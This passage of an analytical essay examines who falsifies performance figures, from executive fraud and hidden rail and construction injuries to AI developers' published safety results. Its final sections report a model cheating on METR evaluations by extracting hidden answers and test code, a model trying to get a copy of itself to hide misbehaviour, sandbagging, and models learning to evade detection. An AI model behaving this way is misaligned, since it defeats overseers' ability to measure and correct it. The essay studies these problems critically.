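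They therefore also measured "vega", the change in the value of an executive's holdings when the share price becomes more volatile. For example, two chief executives might hold the same number of options at a company whose shares trade at $20, one with options to buy at $20 and the other at $5. Counting only what the options would pay if used at once, both gain $5 per option if false profits push the price to $25. If investigators expose the fraud and the price drops to $12, the first loses nothing, because those options would have paid nothing at $20, while the second loses $8 per option. The first has a higher vega and less reason to fear being caught.

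The 2013 results partly settle the dispute. As in earlier studies, delta was linked to misreporting when the researchers used regressions but not when they used matched pairs. Vega was linked to misreporting with both methods, and delta had no further link once the researchers controlled for vega. The link with vega also appeared within individual companies over time, which makes it less likely that a permanent feature of those companies explains it.

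The finding about in-the-money options also held up. It is harder to explain, because executives who hold these options have more to lose. Perhaps some executives misreport in the hope of a gain, and others to protect paper wealth that depends on an inflated share price.

This evidence does not show who falsified anything. A company that gives its chief executive risky pay may also give it to its other top executives, and Armstrong and colleagues found similar results for the chief executive alone and for the five best-paid executives together. Davidson (2022), in *Who did it matters*, compared 1,805 executives with colleagues in the same companies. Those implicated in fraud had significantly stronger share-based incentives than colleagues who were not. They also had stronger incentives than people in similar jobs at companies without a fraud.

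This is better evidence that the people who misreport are the ones who gain, because the colleagues shared an employer and its circumstances. But someone had to decide which executives to implicate, and an investigator looking for a motive will naturally start with whoever stood to make the most money. That could explain some of the difference.

### Finance chiefs: personal gain or pressure from above

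Finance chiefs oversee a company's accounts, so investigations into altered figures often lead to them. *Who Cooks the Books?*, from the Foster School of Business, reports that the SEC named finance chiefs as culpable in its releases more often than anyone else. Penalties included dismissal, fines, criminal charges and limits on future employment.

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, tested whether finance chiefs do it for their own gain or because the chief executive pressures them. They compared companies that the SEC had accused of manipulating their accounts between 1982 and 2005 with companies it had not accused. Four findings favour pressure:

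- Finance chiefs at the accused companies had no stronger share-based incentives than finance chiefs elsewhere.
- Chief executives at the accused companies had stronger incentives than their counterparts, and more power.
- More finance chiefs had left the accused companies in the three years before the manipulation began.
- The SEC was more likely to describe the chief executive than the finance chief as having orchestrated the manipulation, and to demand that the chief executive hand back the gains.

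That would put the finance chief in much the same position as the clerk at the parcel depot. The early departures are the most interesting evidence because they happened before there was a scandal to blame on anyone. Feng and colleagues interpret them as a sign that finance chiefs who refuse to take part can lose their jobs. But finance chiefs may also choose to leave struggling companies, which may have more reason to misreport. The researchers also assumed that finance chiefs knew about the manipulation, which is usually reasonable given their job.

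Other research supports the pressure explanation. Florackis and Sainani (2020) cite a study in which finance chiefs were more likely to lose their jobs after accounting irregularities, apparently as scapegoats, if the chief executive was powerful. They also cite a survey in which pressure from the chief executive to obey affected finance chiefs' reporting decisions.

In a doctoral dissertation that used restatements and enforcement actions, Kutter found that finance chiefs influenced misreporting more than chief executives did, especially when it was fraudulent. *CFO promotion based incentives and earnings management* describes the research on the two roles as mixed, and suggests that the prospect of promotion may also tempt finance chiefs. Comparing shareholdings would miss that gain.

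These results may be compatible. If a chief executive wants a false profit figure, whether the fraud happens depends heavily on the finance chief's willingness to produce it, so the choice of finance chief could have a large effect even where the idea came from the chief executive. Weili Ge and Terry Shevlin, two of the researchers who worked with Feng, therefore argue that changing executives' pay is not enough. Shevlin suggests protecting finance chiefs from their bosses, for instance by having them report directly to the board's audit committee, although he admits this is difficult in practice.

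### Division managers and the figures they send up

A company's head office builds its accounts from figures that divisions supply, so a false figure can come from someone well below the finance chief. MyEducator's *Motivations for Financial Statement Fraud* notes that division managers sometimes overstate their results to meet the company's expectations, particularly when failure has serious consequences.

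Division managers' bonuses can give them reasons to understate profit as well as overstate it. Suppose a manager earns a bonus only if the division's profit reaches $10 million, and the bonus stops growing at $12 million. If the true profit is $9.8 million, the manager gains by recording January's sales in December. If it is $13 million, the last $1 million adds nothing to the bonus, so the manager gains by holding some sales back until next year. If it is $6 million, the bonus is out of reach, and the manager may as well record some of next year's costs now to make next year's bonus easier to earn.

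A search for inflated profits would find only the first of these managers. Across a large company, the overstatements and understatements could partly cancel out, so the published total could be nearly right even though several of the figures behind it were false. The managers would be gaming a bonus scheme that head office designed, but head office would be one of the victims, as at the telecommunications company where sales managers deceived their leaders.

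Feng and colleagues mention unusual cases in which division managers and the chief executive invent sales together and hide them from the finance chief. These cases involve people above and below the finance chief, but a study of job titles might wrongly count the finance chief as a participant too.

Large frauds can involve people at several levels. The textbook describes one in which managers inflated operating income by more than $500 million over two years, over a third of the total the company reported. More than 20 people took part, including virtually all of the senior management, among them the chief executive and two finance chiefs, and other senior accounting staff. When so many people cooperate, it makes little sense to attribute the misreporting to one of them, but it is still worth asking who could have stopped it.

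### How behaviour varies by rank in an accounting firm

Studies of companies' accounts rarely include the staff who do the routine work. Beekes, Otley and Ururuka (2014), in *Factors influencing Quality Threatening Behaviour in a Big Four Accounting Firm*, surveyed a British regional office of one of the four largest accounting firms. They asked everyone from trainees to directors how often they did five things, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). The most common was under-recording the time a task had taken, which averaged 3.1, and the least common was skipping necessary procedures, at 2.2. The others were acting for the short term, acting against one's own judgement, and staying late to look hard-working.

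Across all five, managers scored highest, at 2.7, and directors lowest, at 2.2. But the difference between ranks was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for factors such as how fairly people felt the firm treated them. An earlier version of the research, *Explaining Adverse Behavioural Impact of Performance Management Systems* (Ururuka, Otley and Beekes, 2009), found no difference between ranks.

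Managers and trainees responded differently to targets. Managers with harder targets reported more of this behaviour, while trainees with harder targets reported less. Trainees reported more of it when their bosses judged them mainly on hitting short-term targets, an effect that was not significant at higher ranks. The same system of targets can therefore produce gaming at both levels for different reasons, so relaxing managers' targets might not change how trainees behave.

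Pressure from senior staff can lead junior auditors to falsify their timesheets. Audit firms often agree a fixed fee with the client, so extra hours reduce the profit. Ururuka and colleagues cite interviews in which relatively junior auditors said they under-recorded their hours because managers asked them to, openly or by implication, while partners pressed those managers to keep to the budget. The junior auditor makes the false entry and does the unpaid work, and the manager's audit appears to be within budget. The next year's budget may then be based on the false hours, a ratchet effect like the one at Wells Fargo.

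About 1,000 people received the survey, but the researchers could use only 215 responses, including just 14 from directors. The partners, who run the firm, did not take part. The regional chairman sent the invitations and the firm had a say in the wording of the questions, so staff may have been cautious about admitting to anything despite the promise of anonymity.

### Why enforcement cases cannot show where misreporting starts

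The SEC chooses which cases to bring, so the share of its cases that name a chief executive is not a reliable estimate of the share of frauds that start at the top.

Suppose chief executives start 100 frauds and division managers start 300. The regulator acts on 20 per cent of the chief executives' frauds, because those frauds are large and convicting a chief executive attracts attention, but on only 2 per cent of the division managers' frauds. It therefore brings 20 cases against chief executives and 6 against division managers. Chief executives account for 77 per cent of the cases, although they started 25 per cent of the frauds.

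Nobody can correct the count because the real detection rates are unknown. They may differ by rank for innocent reasons. A division manager's false entry is often too small to affect the whole company's accounts, and the company can dismiss the manager without telling anyone. The regulator's routine also matters. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted 68 actions in the 2022 fiscal year, against 66 individuals and 37 firms, and the SEC brought half of them in the last three months of that year.

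The bias can also protect chief executives. If a powerful chief executive can make the finance chief take the blame, finance chiefs will be overrepresented in the record. The SEC's releases most often named finance chiefs as culpable, but more often described chief executives as the organisers, so the result depends on which of these is counted. Those descriptions are also allegations by a regulator that had to build a case against someone.

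Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC may have missed frauds at some of the companies they treated as honest. They argue that this would distort their results only if the SEC systematically pursued companies with powerful, highly paid chief executives, and say they know of no evidence that it does. Their argument is fair regarding which companies the SEC investigates, but less reassuring about whom the SEC then blames within those companies.

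That second problem does not affect the evidence on finance chiefs who left before the manipulation began, because the SEC had no part in their departure. Accruals avoid both problems, since researchers can calculate them for any company with adequate published accounts, but accruals cannot prove that anyone lied. To find out how much misreporting starts with division managers, researchers would need to check divisional figures at randomly chosen companies, including ones that nobody suspects.

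## Injury records on railways, building sites and refineries

An injury rate is a metric that organisations offer as evidence of safety. A low rate can mean that few people got hurt or that few injuries were recorded, much as a low score on an AI developer's test for dangerous abilities can mean that the model is safe or that the test is poor.

To calculate the rate, an employer counts the injuries serious enough to qualify, divides by the hours everyone worked, and multiplies by a fixed number such as 100,000. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, calls the result its accident frequency rate, and for 2009/10 it set a target of 0.196. A contractor with that target and a million hours worked in a year would have a rate of 0.1 after one reported injury and 0.2 after two, so the second report would put it over the target.

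The British regulations, known as RIDDOR, required employers to report "major" injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, and "lost time" injuries, which then meant any that left someone unable to do their normal work for more than three days in a row. American employers keep an injury log under similar rules. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), OSHA, the federal safety regulator, uses these figures to choose which workplaces to inspect, and many insurers use them to set premiums. An American employer therefore gains from a low injury rate even if it pays nobody a bonus for one.

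### How an injury disappears

The injured person may say nothing and struggle on at work, or recover during days off already on the roster, leaving no record for an auditor to find.

A supervisor can also reclassify the injury. If a track worker sprains a wrist and comes back the next day to answer phones, the supervisor can record that no time was lost. Under RIDDOR the injury still counts if the worker cannot do all their normal duties for more than three days. A supervisor can also attribute a back injury to an old complaint, even if lifting something at work caused it.

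A contractor may leave an injury to one of its workers out of its report to the client. Some railway contractors also lowered their injury rate without hiding injuries, by assigning extra working hours to a project.

### Estimating the missing injuries at Network Rail

In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation raised concerns that Network Rail and its contractors were reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major one. Less serious injuries normally outnumber serious ones and are easier to hide. After pressure from the Unite trade union, Network Rail's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) used accident data, 81 interviews and 36 contributions to a confidential reporting line.

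The reviewers treated the number of major injuries as roughly reliable and judged that this kind of work should produce up to three lost-time injuries for each major one. If a division reported 50 major and 60 lost-time injuries, for example, they would expect 150 lost-time injuries and conclude that 90 had gone unreported. They estimated that Network Rail's maintenance and projects divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years, or 37 to 42 per cent of the true total. For the whole company, they estimated that 27 to 34 per cent had gone unreported.

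These estimates depend heavily on the ratio of lost-time injuries to major ones. The construction industry reported a ratio of only about two to one, which would roughly halve the shortfall in the projects division. But the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general safety regulator, thought that most industries under-reported their less serious injuries, so the true ratio in construction was probably higher. When Network Rail went back through its own records, it could identify only 76 more lost-time injuries, so most of the missing injuries are inferred statistically. Many records lacked the necessary detail, and it was too late to ask the people involved.

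Better evidence came in the summer of 2010, when Network Rail reminded staff and contractors what they had to report. Over the next 24 weeks they classed 82 of 801 minor injuries as reportable, compared with 32 of 835 in the same part of the previous year. The reminder corrected some real misunderstandings, especially about light duties, but it came when the regulator was watching, so the increase alone does not show how much of the earlier shortfall was deliberate.

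RSSB concluded that most of it was. This judgement rests mainly on interviews, and the reviewers acknowledged that their interviewees were not a statistically representative sample. The reviewers may also have heard too little about concealment, because some line managers had deliberately kept their staff from seeing the notice about the confidential line.

### League tables and accident-free days

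In 2006 Network Rail began giving teams certificates for going 100, 200 or 300 days without a reportable accident. Teams that reached 365 days also received branded fleeces and mugs, and some people wore the fleeces with pride. In October 2007 the director of maintenance introduced a safety league table for his 40 local units, and the bottom ten had to explain their position to him.

In the 2008/09 table, a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury but could earn up to 80 for investigating it well. It could lose more by missing a certificate, because certificates also earned points. Under the 2009/10 rules, an average unit of 430 people would lose 4,300 points if an injury made it miss the 365-day award. The lowest-scoring unit in the country finished that year with 28,400 points.

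Network Rail later recalculated the 2009/10 table without the injury measures. The top and bottom units did not change. The unit that moved furthest fell nine places, from 29th to 38th, so its injury record had kept it out of the bottom ten. Managers' safety tours supplied about 40 per cent of the points, but frontline staff thought that reported accidents had the biggest effect on the table.

Much of the pressure fell on section managers, who ran teams of roughly 10 to 50 people. Notice boards showed how many days each of them had gone without a reportable accident. After an accident, the section manager had to go to London to see the director of maintenance. These meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety, but section managers expected a reprimand. Some people told the reviewers that section managers punished those who reported injuries by withholding overtime or giving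 them bad shifts. Staff also noticed that some senior managers' first question was no longer how the injured person was but how long he was likely to be off.

Frontline staff told the reviewers that neither the table nor the accident target would stop them reporting an injury, but they had other reasons to keep quiet. Network Rail was reorganising and cutting jobs, and people feared that reporting an accident would mark them out for redundancy. Many believed, mostly wrongly, that time off after an accident counted towards a warning for poor attendance. Someone who had caused their own accident might expect a reprimand. Some maintenance teams also had a macho culture in which reporting an injury looked weak, and close-knit colleagues sometimes helped an injured person to keep working.

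### Contractors and the fear of losing work

About 80 per cent of the estimated shortfall was in the projects division, where most of the injured people worked for contractors. Network Rail considered a contractor's accident rate when deciding whether to give it work. In 2006 it suspended one large contractor, Carillion, from bidding because of safety concerns. Some people in the industry believed that Carillion's rate was high partly because it reported injuries honestly. Any contractor that believed this had a reason to hide injuries, whether or not it was true.

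The direct payments at stake were smaller. Four companies that renewed track shared a pool of up to £1 million a year according to their scores on a range of measures. The accident rate made up 6 per cent of the score. RSSB estimated that missing the accident target might cost a company up to £100,000 in a good year. At another contractor, a single reportable accident cut the company bonus by 10 to 15 per cent.

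Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting such injuries, so this misreporting was directed, although nobody at Network Rail had ordered it. In other cases Network Rail or a contractor paid injured people to come back on light duties. People on "zero-hours" contracts, which guarantee no work, may have done up to 80 per cent of the work done by contract staff. They were not paid while off sick and feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. Employers also found it hard to check whether a temporary worker was fit for normal duties four days after an injury, so some injuries could go unreported unintentionally.

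### Whether directors hid injuries for their bonuses

Unite claimed that managers encouraged contractors not to report injuries, according to Construction Enquirer. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reported that Unite also criticised Network Rail for paying seven directors bonuses that depended partly on safety.

RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone not to report an injury, or had manipulated the figures to protect their bonuses. No formula linked the accident rate to directors' pay. In 2009/10 other measures reduced their bonuses to 71 per cent of the maximum. The pay committee then cut the awards by a further fifth, mainly because of safety and the deaths of three workers. However, it also noted progress on safety measures, including a false 30 per cent fall in the accident rate. The reviewers thought accurate figures would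 have made little or no difference, since the missing injuries would have raised the company's combined measure of harm to workers by only about 5.5 per cent.

That is a reasonable answer about directors, but injuries were more closely linked to pay for some managers below them. The accident rate counted towards regional maintenance directors' performance ratings, and league-table scores counted towards local managers' ratings. These ratings affected bonuses. RSSB did not think the link to pay had caused much of the under-reporting, and the managers it interviewed spoke more about reprimands and league position than about bonuses.

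Directors also had some warning, because the regulator had mentioned the falling ratio of lost-time to major injuries in papers it sent to Network Rail for 2007/08 and 2008/09, though it did not ask for any action. Directors believed that accidents were falling because of their own safety measures, such as better gloves and a ban on using Stanley knives to strip cables. This was plausible, since these measures would prevent more minor injuries than serious ones. But Network Rail did not formally audit its safety data, and RSSB found no sign that the company's leaders had considered how the targets might affect reporting.

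Network Rail commissioned the review and commented on a draft, which is some reason for caution about the review's gentle treatment of the directors. However, the panel that checked the findings included the regulator and three trade unions, and all its members said they recognised the findings.

### What happened as each incentive arrived

RSSB's figures allow a rough test of whether Network Rail's targets or frontline habits caused the under-reporting. They show how many lost-time injuries each division recorded per major injury, after Network Rail corrected the errors it could find.

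| Year | Maintenance | Projects, mostly contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Six four-week periods after the 2010 reminder | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Network Rail began monitoring contractors' accident rates in 2004/05, and the ratio for its projects division was already low the following year. The maintenance ratio stayed near the expected level until the league table was introduced, then fell sharply in the table's first two full years. The league table did not apply to the projects division. The macho culture among track workers was presumably much the same in 2005 as in 2008, so it cannot easily explain this timing.

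Each division had only about 40 to 60 major injuries a year, so a few cases could change the ratio noticeably. The job cuts and the growth of temporary work came in the same period. Network Rail also removed reported injuries and accident-free certificates from the league table after the problem came to light, so the recovery does not show whether the reminder, the new scoring or the regulator's attention mattered most. Still, the timing suggests that people across much of the company misreported injuries under pressure, and that fear and loyalty among frontline staff helped keep injuries hidden.

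### Company logs and insurance records in construction

Researchers can look for missing injuries more directly if a second record exists. During the construction of Denver International Airport, injury rates based on workers' insurance claims were twice the official rate for that industry and place. But the project may have been more dangerous than average, so it is better to compare two records of the same workers.

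*Organizational under-reporting of injury rates* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large construction site with the records of the site's insurance programme. It also surveyed 1,390 of the contractors' employees about safety climate, meaning how workers perceive their employer's safety policies and practices. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent for those with a good one.

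If these percentages held elsewhere, a client could choose the wrong contractor. Suppose a contractor with a poor climate has 200 injuries and one of the same size with a good climate has 100. The first would log 38 and the second 53, so the more dangerous company would look safer.

The comparison also helps to show who left the injuries out. Somebody had already reported each injury in the insurance records, so the worker's silence cannot explain why it was missing from the log. Someone in the company must have left it out, though that could have been a clerk who misunderstood the rules or a manager who chose to omit it.

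Injuries that workers never mention are missing from both records, so researchers have to ask workers about them. In a survey of 425 employees, Probst and Estrada (2010) found about two and a half unreported accidents for every reported one. Under-reporting was higher where the safety climate was poor or supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. A later survey of 1,238 employees at 33 organisations also linked under-reporting to how supervisors enforced safety, and less consistently to the climate of the whole organisation. These surveys rely on memory, but they suggest that an immediate boss can affect whether people report accidents, as the section managers did at Network Rail.

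A poor safety climate may not always be the cause of the injuries linked to it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2016) points out that studies have often compared workers' views of safety with earlier injuries. Someone whose employer ignored their injury could well rate its safety climate lower afterwards.

### Rewards for low injury counts

GAO estimated from a survey that 22 per cent of American manufacturers in 2010 rewarded staff for having few reported injuries, and 14 per cent rewarded safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. Other policies that might discourage reporting were more common. Almost 70 per cent of manufacturers had a system for disciplining unsafe behaviour, and 56 per cent tested staff for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

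Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought rewards for low injury counts might discourage reporting, especially when the reward was large and the injury easy to hide. If management will withhold a whole team's bonus when one person reports a sprain, that person's frontline colleagues have a reason to pressure them not to report it.

The research at the time was inconclusive. GAO found only two studies that tested whether reward schemes affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one looked at rewards for low injury counts. It asked nurses in two states how often people at the nurses' workplaces reported injuries, and the nurses' impressions could have been wrong. Researchers rarely have access to medical records that would reveal the injuries people hid.

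The evidence on drug testing after accidents was somewhat better. A study of a large retail chain found signs that this testing discouraged people from reporting relatively minor injuries that were easy to hide. This resembles the pattern at Network Rail, where lost-time injuries disappeared from the figures much faster than major ones.

GAO's survey also found that, among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates rewarded staff for low injury counts, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. The survey cannot show that the clients' requests caused this difference, and larger manufacturers were more likely to have such schemes anyway. But it suggests that a client's demand for a low rate could lead an employer to offer rewards that give workers a reason to hide injuries.

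### Texas City: a falling injury rate before an explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel found that BP had significantly improved personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts. Izundu reported the panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

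An accurate injury rate can miss this danger. In an invented example, a refinery has 20 injuries a year, mostly falls, cuts and strains. Poor maintenance then raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected deaths rise from 0.015 to 0.3 a year, but in 49 years out of 50 there is no explosion and the injury count stays at about 20. If managers also buy better gloves and handrails, the count falls even though the refinery has become more dangerous.

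The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without a major accident can make people complacent. BP's incentives did little to correct this. GAO noted that workers' bonuses depended partly on low injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that managers' performance contracts counted injuries but included no measure of process safety. The bonuses also gave workers a reason to hide injuries, so the rates may not have been fully accurate.

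Even if workers had recorded every injury honestly, BP's leaders would not have learned from the injury rate that an explosion was likely. The people who chose the measure are mainly responsible for relying on it. Workers could have told them about dangerous equipment, but according to GAO, the panel found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

OSHA's focus on injury rates left a similar gap in its inspections. The Chemical Safety Board criticised it for failing to enforce its process safety rules at refineries while concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). A refinery with a low rate was therefore less likely to attract the inspectors who might have found the danger. The Board asked BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance.

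## Safety figures published by AI developers

When an AI developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card describing its tests of the model and its judgement of the risks. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Others measure behaviour, such as how often the model deceives its users. Most leading developers also have a safety framework, a published policy that states which test results trigger which safeguards.

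Developers also publish capability scores for skills such as coding and mathematics, and they want these to be high because they help sell the model. A high score for hacking is less welcome, because it may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. But a model that is good at coding is often good at hacking too, so a developer may want the same model to score high on coding and low on hacking.

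### From the test to the system card

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it 100 tasks. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model completes 50 or more. The result depends on how the developer runs the test.

| What the developer does | Who can decide this | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the public version, which refuses many of the tasks | Test engineers, or a manager with a deadline | 24 |
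| Tests a version that does not refuse | Research managers, who must get someone to build it | 38 |
| Also gives that version better tools and more time | Test engineers, within a budget that executives set | 47 |
| Also allows five attempts at each task and counts any success | Test engineers | 61 |
| Then fails the model on 14 tasks where it found the answer without carrying out the attack | Whoever writes the marking rules | 47 |

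Every number in the table is accurate, but only one puts the model over the threshold. A team that wanted to release the model could stop after any of the first three rows without recording anything false. It might also stop for a good reason, since better tools and repeated attempts take time and computing power. In a hospital, by contrast, there is usually one correct date, and anyone who enters a different one is mistaken or lying.

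The model itself can also raise its score by cheating, as in the last row, or lower it by holding back when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Published safety figures also depend on which dangers a developer chooses to test for. If research managers leave one out, the developer will have no results to report for it, and the engineers who run the other tests can do little about that.

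### Who sets the threshold and approves the release

The consequences of the engineers' score depend on a policy that senior leaders can rewrite. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, sorting models and safeguards into numbered levels and promising to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy, which Anthropic had updated eight days before the release, did not define level 4 as promised.

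Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current framework did contain capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Changing the promise did not require a test engineer to alter any scores. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document but did not highlight it in the main list of revisions on its website.

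People can also disagree about what a framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI denied breaking the framework and argued that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Neither side disputed the score. They disagreed about the wording of the rule, which senior leaders control.

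An executive usually makes the final decision. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, must also approve the assessment. Sharma, who advises on international AI standards, calls these substantive safeguards but asks what would happen if the executives, the board and the trust disagreed.

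### Four ways a published figure can mislead

A published safety figure may be wrong. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart saying that the model had behaved deceptively in 50 per cent of a set of coding tests. The correct figure, which OpenAI gave in its written announcement, was 16.5 per cent. The mistake made the model look worse, so it was probably due to carelessness. An error that made the model look better would be more suspicious, but a single error in either direction does not prove a motive.

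A developer can also publish accurate results that support its case and leave out others. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen et al., 2025) reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that the developers rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. In the invented cyber test, a selective developer would publish only the 24, the result with safeguards, which describes what an ordinary user could get the model to do. The 38, the result without safeguards, is a better guide to the danger if someone steals the model or gets round its safeguards.

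A third possibility is that the test is too weak to find the problem. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using tasks that took people up to about a day. One scoring method gave a result far beyond the range in which METR trusted its tasks. A developer's report that a model had shown no dangerous ability on such a test could be true but offer little reassurance.

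An accurate report can come too late to be useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until mid-April. Google said it regarded the March version as experimental, but people used the model for those three weeks without being able to see what Google's safety tests had found.

Different people are likely to be responsible for different problems with published safety figures. An engineer acting alone could enter a false score. Leaving results out of a system card usually involves whoever edits it, and a weak test may be the fault of its designer or of the manager who refused to pay for a better one. Executives normally decide when to release a model, so they bear most of the responsibility for publishing safety results after the release.

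### Llama 4: the version on the leaderboard

The best-known accusation of gaming against an AI developer concerns capability scores, not safety. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of language models. It entered a version of one model, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This experimental version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd.

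Meta mentioned in its announcement that the entry was an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The score was accurate for the model people voted on, but it misled readers who assumed they could download that model, which makes it selective reporting.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview with the *Financial Times* as he was leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit", and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, no single version of the model had earned all the scores in the published table.

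LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving to launch his own company and had fallen out with Meta over its direction. The Decoder said he painted a grim picture of its AI operation. Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle had instead attributed the difficulty of reproducing Meta's results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. That could explain why outsiders got varying results from the released model, but not why Meta entered a different model on LMArena.

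It is not publicly known who chose the versions. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work under a new head. He may have reacted this way because his staff had deceived him, but he may also have been embarrassed that outsiders had noticed, or disappointed with the model. LeCun's account supports a finding against the team, but it does not show whether an executive asked for the scores or whether the team was trying to satisfy executives who did not know how it got them.

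### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model and three results

METR's "50 per cent time horizon" measures how long a task a model can handle. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains it as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR also uses this capability score to judge the danger that a model could take over AI research from people.

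GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed how METR would test its work. METR (2026) therefore calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
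|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent and its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. Leaving out the cheating gives a rate of 67 per cent, or four out of six. That also puts the horizon above 20 hours, but it relies on fewer tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the range of plausible horizons became extremely wide.

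METR's usual rule makes sense for judging whether a model can do useful work, because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. The rule is less obviously right for judging danger. A model that can work out how to expose a hidden test may have a skill that a hacker would want, and the rule gives it no credit for that. The rule also produced the lowest, and therefore most reassuring, of the three figures.

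The rule was already the standard method, so METR did not choose it to suit OpenAI. METR also published all three results and said it considered none of them robust. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. If OpenAI had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have been correct under a reasonable rule, but readers would not have known how much the figure depended on that rule.

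Test engineers also had some influence, because METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report, as they did for an earlier METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

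### When fewer signs of misbehaviour could be bad news

Nobody is known to have told GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing tests, which could teach a model to pass by any means. That would resemble the pressure a target puts on staff. However, METR did not establish what caused the cheating, and a model may not have motives as a clerk does.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR said it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less often, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

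Network Rail's falling injury count could also have meant either fewer injuries or fewer reports, and its section managers had a reason to want fewer reports because they feared a reprimand. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding a comparable mistake. To reduce the pressure on GPT-5.6 Sol to hide its intentions, OpenAI did not penalise the model in training for what it wrote in its reasoning before answering.

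### Asking an AI for a result without asking it to cheat

Safety testers increasingly use AI models for some of their work, so a manager can ask a machine for a good result without telling anyone how to get it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested how people behave in that position.

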